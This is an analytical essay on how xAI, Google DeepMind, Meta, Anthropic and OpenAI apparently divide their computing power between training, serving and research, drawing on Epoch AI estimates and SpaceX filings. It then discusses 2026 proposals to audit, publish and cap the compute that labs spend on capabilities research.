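If serving customers were the main thing keeping flagship runs small, a lab with many chips and few customers should have done a much larger flagship run. xAI, which makes Grok, comes closest to being such a lab. Its parent, SpaceX, counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, compared with around a billion users for OpenAI. xAI also had its own data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Few labs directly rival Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs in size, but both share their parents' chips with search, advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers.

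### How Epoch AI estimates the fleets

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), an online explorer launched in September, estimates the computing power available to five labs. It counts the chips a lab could use, including idle ones, but not those its parent company rents to others. Where it has no figures for a lab's power or spending, it starts from the parent company's chips. Each estimate is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation.

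| Lab | End of 2024, H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's memo on Anthropic's power |
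| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Company statements and satellite images |

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo and assumes that about half of it powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the rest of the fleet. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million for Anthropic is plausible even if OpenAI's power figure is wrong.

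xAI's figure is the firmest, because SpaceX has stated how many chips it installed. The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI probably had another 60,000 or so elsewhere. The main doubt is whether part of the next batch was already running. Epoch AI gave a slightly lower total, 615,000, when it launched the explorer.

### xAI's training runs

xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle in 2024. Colossus 1 opened that September with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and outside analysts think xAI pretrained Grok 3 on about that many, roughly half of its fleet at the end of the year. Ninety days at 40% utilisation would give 3 x 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-4.5.

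xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 indicated about the same amount of pretraining as for Grok 3. The increase came from reinforcement learning (RL). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3. A slide also seemed to show RL using as much compute as pretraining, but did not make clear whether compute was measured in chip-hours or operations. The two measures would give very different results, because RL achieves perhaps a third of the utilisation of pretraining.

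xAI's fleet could have supplied roughly 1.6 billion H100-hours between the opening of Colossus 1 and the release of Grok 4 in July 2025. The first two rows below assume pretraining like Grok 3's.

| Estimate for Grok 4 | FLOP | H100-hours | Share of xAI's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL equal to pretraining in chip-hours | 4 x 10^26 | 430 million | 27% |
| RL equal to pretraining in operations | 6 x 10^26 | 860 million | 54% |
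| Epoch AI | 5 x 10^26 | 246 million | 15% |

The second row is hard to believe because it implies that one model used more than half of the fleet for ten months. If the first row is right, a tenfold increase in RL raised total compute by less than a third from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 x 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, and cost $490 million. It based the chip-hours on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. The FLOP and chip-hour figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or 29% in 8-bit, and 57% is far above the rates that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining or RL. Unless xAI trained largely in 8-bit, the chip-hours are too low or the FLOP count is too high. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit, the same chip-hours would give only 2.6 x 10^26 FLOP, so the size of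 the largest known run could be overstated by a factor of two. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

GPT-4.5's training run took about 184 million chip-hours at the midpoint estimate, or 10% of what OpenAI's fleet could supply in 2024. xAI therefore probably gave its flagship a larger share of its fleet's capacity, about 1.5 to 3 times as large.

Less information is available about later models. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of its listing document, says that xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and expected future models to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", but gives no FLOP or chip count. In a post reposted on Backlist, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, announced that a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training and would soon start RL, but the size of a run can't be worked out from a parameter count alone. The first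 220,000 chips at Colossus 2 could do about 1.3 x 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation, though this is only an estimate of what was possible.

### The split in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX reports its AI business as one segment, which also includes the social network X.

| AI segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D expenses | $0.19 billion | $1.18 billion | $5.06 billion | $2.38 billion |
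| Cost of revenue | $1.66 billion | $1.69 billion | $2.18 billion | $0.46 billion |
| Capital spending | $0.46 billion | $5.63 billion | $12.73 billion | $7.72 billion |

Most of the cost of revenue goes to running X, including payments to people who post there. Cost of revenue was already $1.66 billion in 2023, when xAI had only just launched Grok, so the rise of about $0.5 billion since then roughly measures the cost of serving Grok in 2025.

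R&D expenses include staff costs, but SpaceX breaks down the increase from 2024 to 2025. GPU depreciation rose by $1.67 billion, infrastructure and cloud computing by $1.44 billion, and pay and overheads by $0.78 billion. R&D compute in 2025 must therefore have cost at least $3.1 billion, the sum of the first two increases, and at most $4.3 billion, which is total R&D expenses minus the increase in pay and overheads. That is six to nine times the estimated cost of serving Grok, whereas OpenAI spent about as much on R&D compute as on serving users that year.

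Grok 4's $490 million cost would be 11% to 16% of this R&D compute bill. GPT-4.5's midpoint cost was about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute bill in 2024. The comparison is rough because xAI may have paid for part of Grok 4's training in 2024, and both percentages leave out the labs' other released models. But even with few customers to serve, xAI seems to have spent most of its R&D compute budget on something other than Grok 4.

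Some of that spending may have gone on idle chips, since depreciation is charged whether or not chips are in use. The newsletter The Innovation Attorney points out that SpaceX's filing gives no utilisation rate for its gigawatt of capacity.

### Renting out Colossus

The deal that eased Anthropic's shortage in May 2026 gives it about 325,000 GPUs, in Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that Google called this bridge capacity for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reports that Google could withdraw if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30. The two contracts are worth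 about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves 1.1 million for xAI, and subtracting Google's chips as well leaves a little over 800,000. Colossus 1 holds only about 230,000 GPUs, so Anthropic's contract implies another 95,000 from Colossus 2. If those are Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, subtracting them too leaves xAI about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of the fleet. SpaceX was still adding chips, so xAI's share by October was probably higher.

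In the first version of its listing document, SpaceX said the Anthropic deal let it earn money from "unused compute capacity". In the June amendment, it changed this to "a portion of the compute capacity". Both versions say that SpaceX has enough compute left for its own models. Second Thoughts argues that xAI had become too unimportant to make use of Colossus 1. The original wording supports that view, but SpaceX was about to sell shares, so it also had a good reason to present the deal as taking nothing away from its own lab.

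The contracts also mean that xAI gives up rent when it uses its chips for a flagship training run. On the same assumption about Blackwell chips, Anthropic pays about $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour and Google about $4.50. At those rates, a run using Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would give up $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in rent, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. Both tenants wanted the chips at least partly to serve their own customers, so training at xAI also competes with serving, in this case serving other labs' customers.

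### Inside Alphabet

Google's parent, Alphabet, probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of them in Google's own TPUs, and that 3.4 million were installed and running.

Alphabet's chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that just over half would in 2026. This does not separate DeepMind from everything else. The cloud half includes chips rented to companies such as Anthropic, but also most business use of DeepMind's Gemini models. The internal half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini, along with search, advertising, maps, translation and other products. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half:

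*0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%*

The 35% and 57% are judgments. Epoch AI thinks Google served fewer business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so Gemini probably took less than half of the cloud side. For the internal side, Epoch AI considers "Alphabet-level activities", an expense of $16.8 billion in 2025 that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D expenses, and Google's own TPUs cost it less than rented Nvidia chips. But the expense also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

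SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributed roughly 40% of Google's compute to training at DeepMind, which is difficult to reconcile with Alphabet's official split. If half of the total went to Cloud, only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising and all other internal uses. Alphabet did not say whether its split refers to power, money or computing speed, so the two figures may use different units.

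### Inside Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks 1.7 million of them were running. Many ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are now large models, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. But the core business also needs offices, ordinary servers and other things unrelated to AI, so its recommenders could get less than half of the AI spending. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If all of the 30% not spent on AI goes to the core business, recommenders get 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending.

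Industry analysts guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the chips Meta added that year to its AI lab. Epoch AI's median estimate of the lab's share is 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and it calls this estimate "vibe-sy". Epoch also adds a small amount of rented compute.

In May 2026, before it built these models, Epoch AI suggested as a first guess that each lab had about half of its parent company's compute. The later figures of 46% and 52% provide little independent confirmation because they use much of the same evidence, and neither company has published its lab's share. The uncertainty is large enough to change the ranking. At the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had slightly less computing power than Anthropic if it had a third of Google's running chips, and more than OpenAI if it had two-thirds.

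Meta has disclosed the size of some training runs. It used 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model and 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had the equivalent of 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so Behemoth's cluster was about 13% of the lab's computing power (range 7% to 26%). Meta had also built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but may never have used all of it for a single run. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which could equally mean more experiments or a larger flagship model.

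### Whether fewer customers led to larger runs and better models

xAI's record suggests that low demand from users helps a lab make a large run but does not ensure that it will. With the smallest fleet of the five labs, xAI made the largest run known to outsiders. Its computing power then more than doubled by the end of 2025, when the whole fleet could have repeated Grok 4's 5 x 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Yet Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026, and by then SpaceX was renting out much of the fleet. Serving Grok's users cannot explain that delay. Grok 5 may have broken the record without outsiders knowing, and building a new site, preparing data or fixing a recipe could also have taken time.

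The larger runs probably helped xAI catch up. It was founded only in 2023, and SpaceX says Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, within two years of its first release. But this is only one benchmark, and SpaceX chose it for a document meant to sell shares.

They did not give xAI a lasting lead. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and some of them set performance records. Anthropic had a year of better methods to draw on, so the comparison does not show that xAI wasted its compute. In one commentator's opinion, published in Second Thoughts in spring 2026, xAI, Meta and Google were all spending as much as the leaders at the time without matching their results. The commentator blamed departures of key staff at xAI and changes of leadership at Meta. If those were the causes, giving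 the flagship model a bigger share of compute would not have solved either company's problem.

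## The 2026 proposal to publish and cap the compute used for capabilities research

No frontier lab regularly publishes how it divides its compute, and in 2026 this became a policy issue. That August, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Pacing means delaying the point at which companies develop AIs of a given capability. Checking that a lab is doing this requires knowing what it uses its chips for.

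### What training-compute rules count

Existing rules mostly count the compute behind one model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used to enhance the model before release, such as through pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also include synthetic data generation. But the total doesn't show how much compute the lab used on its other models and research.

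The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). With these powers, it could learn more about a lab than it does from the FLOP count.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, but one larger model is enough to bring Anthropic under the law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used the same compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI released o1-mini at about that time. The model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics,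 yet the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can define training compute precisely. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, should the lost work count twice? Should an experimental technique count if it was applied to the model and achieved nothing? If one model discovers a better architecture, should the compute behind it count towards the next model? If states answer differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

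Some people would rather regulate companies than models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. OpenAI and Anthropic spend far more than that, while MiniMax, with R&D expenses of $253 million in 2025, spent far less. Such a rule would cover failed runs and experiments without anyone having to assign them to a model, but it would not show what the companies spent the money on.

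### Logging, classifying and publishing

In November 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use compute, and then move much of that compute away from capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean are members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

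Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, who started the job, and which model and data it involved. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. Chips that are switched off, held as spares or not yet installed would count as idle.

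Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest on the proposal's website that the company publish the result every two weeks, with the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error rate and any discrepancies an outside auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. The auditor would verify all this. Companies could start by including the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later move them to financial disclosures, where misreporting has more serious consequences.

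Larsen and Dean illustrate the proposal with the two divisions below. Both are invented examples, not measurements of any lab.

| Use of compute | Example without pacing | Example after reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other serving of customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
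| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is inferred from the other figures. A cap would apply to the first two rows, whose combined share falls from 66% to 20%. The starting point is plausible for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but not for OpenAI in 2025, when serving users took about half of its compute.

### The one-year delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AIs rapidly improve themselves) by a year. This cap is stricter than the 20% cap in their example.

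A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a lab's compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, capabilities research will be using as much compute as before the cut in about 13 months. If total compute only doubles each year, this will take more than two years. Slower growth is possible. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may soon use so much of the world's compute that they can no longer grow much faster than chip production.

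This calculation isn't how Larsen and Dean made their estimate, and it leaves out the way each improvement in AI speeds up the next. But it shows two of the assumptions that matter, the share a lab would otherwise have used and the growth of its fleet. Others are harder to check:

- The companies at the frontier all keep to the cap, and auditors can tell if they don't.
- Work outside the cap contributes little to capabilities. In its August proposal, which left 5% of compute for capabilities research, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research would accidentally contribute as much as another 5%.
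- Research slows substantially when it has less compute, even if AIs do more of the thinking.
- Without the cap, an intelligence explosion would come soon enough for a cap in 2027 to delay it.

The last assumption is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. This required AIs to become able to do more research tasks and to need less compute for the tasks they could already do. Recent progress on the first seems fast enough, but progress on the second is so close to the required rate that it could be just above or just below it.

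Amodei has proposed a different way to slow AI progress, in which labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

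In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026), Lifland and Dean rate compute caps as about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

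Larsen and Dean say that a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AIs from taking over, and that governments should use the time to adopt a more durable policy. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

### What counts as capabilities research

The cap can work only as well as its definition of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these.

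Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a more detailed definition. They want a definition that would slow AI progress if a regulator restricted the work it covers, that holds up when companies try to get around it, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They think it matters little how jobs that use very little compute are classified.

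Westover and Sheffield exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development from their definition, although counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. They want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and they exempt product work because serving outside users spreads power and information about what the models can do. Adapting an existing model to an insurer's claims forms would presumably be narrow product work, but improving its general reasoning would not, even if the insurer had asked for it.

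Evaluation can be either safety or capabilities research. Testing whether a finished model will help someone make a weapon is safety work. Scoring forty small models to choose the best data mixture is part of an experiment on data, so it counts towards the cap under Larsen and Dean's rule. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also be either. A project to detect deception could be narrow safety work, but one that finds a flaw in the training recipe and makes the next model stronger affects capabilities. Often nobody knows in advance which kind a project will be.

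Compute used for customer conversations counts as serving unless the company later trains on those conversations or a paraphrase of them. If it does, it has to count that compute under capabilities instead, which is why the example has a separate 2%. Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, companies would agree not to train on customer data at all.

Under a strict cap, companies would have reasons to relabel capabilities research as other work. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand that pressure, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The share also depends on how disputed projects are classified. If half of the 11% for other R&D in the reallocated example improved capabilities, the capabilities share would be nearly 26% instead of 20%.

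The AI Futures Project had earlier tried to avoid the classification problem by requiring openness. In August it suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, and that they publish the code and results of that research. A company that used this 25% to improve capabilities would pay for the chips and then share the benefits with its competitors.

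### Secrecy, cost and labs outside the scheme

Publication has a commercial cost, so a safety team that has to publish its code may avoid testing the company's best models and methods, which would make its research less useful. The August proposal allows exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and starts with a minimum of only 5% while companies and auditors work out the details.

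Compute percentages reveal much less than code. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors need to see the records but the public doesn't strictly have to. Anthropic has already published a week's figures for some uses of its R&D compute, so labs evidently can release such numbers. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its study of the company, and a full audit would expose similar material to outsiders.

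A second objection is that slower research delays useful products along with dangerous ones. IFP, an American think tank, lists economic growth and new cures among the possible losses. It prefers a conditional rule, under which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and companies would have to move resources elsewhere only after crossing a threshold.

The compute for safety also may not have to come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take it from either capabilities research or serving customers. Taking it from serving doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. If customers value better models enough, taking the compute from serving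 loses less value.

In Gan's baseline, doing more safety research early, with compute taken from customers, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one percentage point further. The result depends on safety research reducing risk as much as the model assumes. Larsen and Dean's example instead gives customers more than twice as much compute, so that the company would earn revenue from chips it could no longer use for research. At a time when Anthropic earned roughly six dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving, a cap might even have raised its short-term profits.

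Labs outside the scheme could catch up while the others waited. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used under half. The rest is spread among many owners rather than held by one rival lab, but an American rule for a few companies would not cover most of the world's AI chips.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models and using American algorithms. Slower American progress would therefore slow China as well, and the United States could lift the cap if its lead became too small. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that a domestic cap would be temporary.

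In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes the more basic complaint that there is no agreement on what pacing means in practice. He still expects governments to try it, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Small runs and better algorithms

Better algorithms can make a small training run as powerful as an earlier large one. Lifland uses this to argue against rules that only delay large runs. While a lab waited for permission to train, its researchers would keep finding improvements, and the next run could use all of them. Someone could also steal the improvements first. A cap on all capabilities research would also slow the search for improvements.

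The cap would not necessarily stop large training runs. At 30% utilisation, an allowance of 15% of OpenAI's late-2025 fleet would provide about 6 x 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But a run of that size would leave nothing for experiments or synthetic data during those three months. If OpenAI gave final runs a tenth of the allowance, the same share they received of its R&D spending in 2024, they would get only 6 x 10^25 FLOP in that time. Under the cap, a lab would have to choose between experiments and a flagship run much more often than it does now.

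Even so, researchers with 15% of a growing fleet would keep finding better algorithms. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage cap would add most of its extra time while AIs are still relatively weak. It would prefer that time to come later, when the risks are greater and the AIs could help more with safety research.

### An earlier forecast of the division

For AI 2027, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, Dean tried in April 2025 to predict how a leading lab would divide its compute. He based the lab on OpenAI and, in *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), called this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast".

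| | Forecast | Reported or estimated since |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, 2024 | 33% | 26% at OpenAI |
| Serving, 2025 | 30% | About half at OpenAI, 40% at Anthropic |
| Serving, 2026 | 28% | Under a third at Anthropic in the first half |
| Training runs, 2024 | 40% | 7% at OpenAI for final runs of released models |
| Leading lab's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 0.9 million at OpenAI |
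| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 x 10^27 FLOP | 5 x 10^26 FLOP, the largest known |

The forecast shares are percentages of computing power, while most of the later ones are percentages of spending, so small differences between them mean little. The 40% and the 7% also differ in scope, because Dean included all large training runs, whether or not they led to a released model. In its investor documents, OpenAI classified 44% of its 2024 compute spending as training, which is close to Dean's 40%.

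Dean was about right on the size of the fleet, but the run he expected by early 2026 was eight times as large as any publicly known run. He had assumed that training runs would continue to use 40% of a growing total of compute, and that most of this would go into one flagship model at a time. The gap could be smaller if a lab has done a larger run in secret.

He also expected research experiments to take only 6% of compute in 2026, and to overtake training runs in the second half of 2027, when AIs would be doing much of the research. The labs use only a small share of their compute for final training runs, which suggests that experiments may already take much more than 6%. The disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would not show whether they do, because experiments, synthetic data and final training runs would all be counted together as capabilities R&D. A lab would have to report final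 runs separately, which it could do from the same database.
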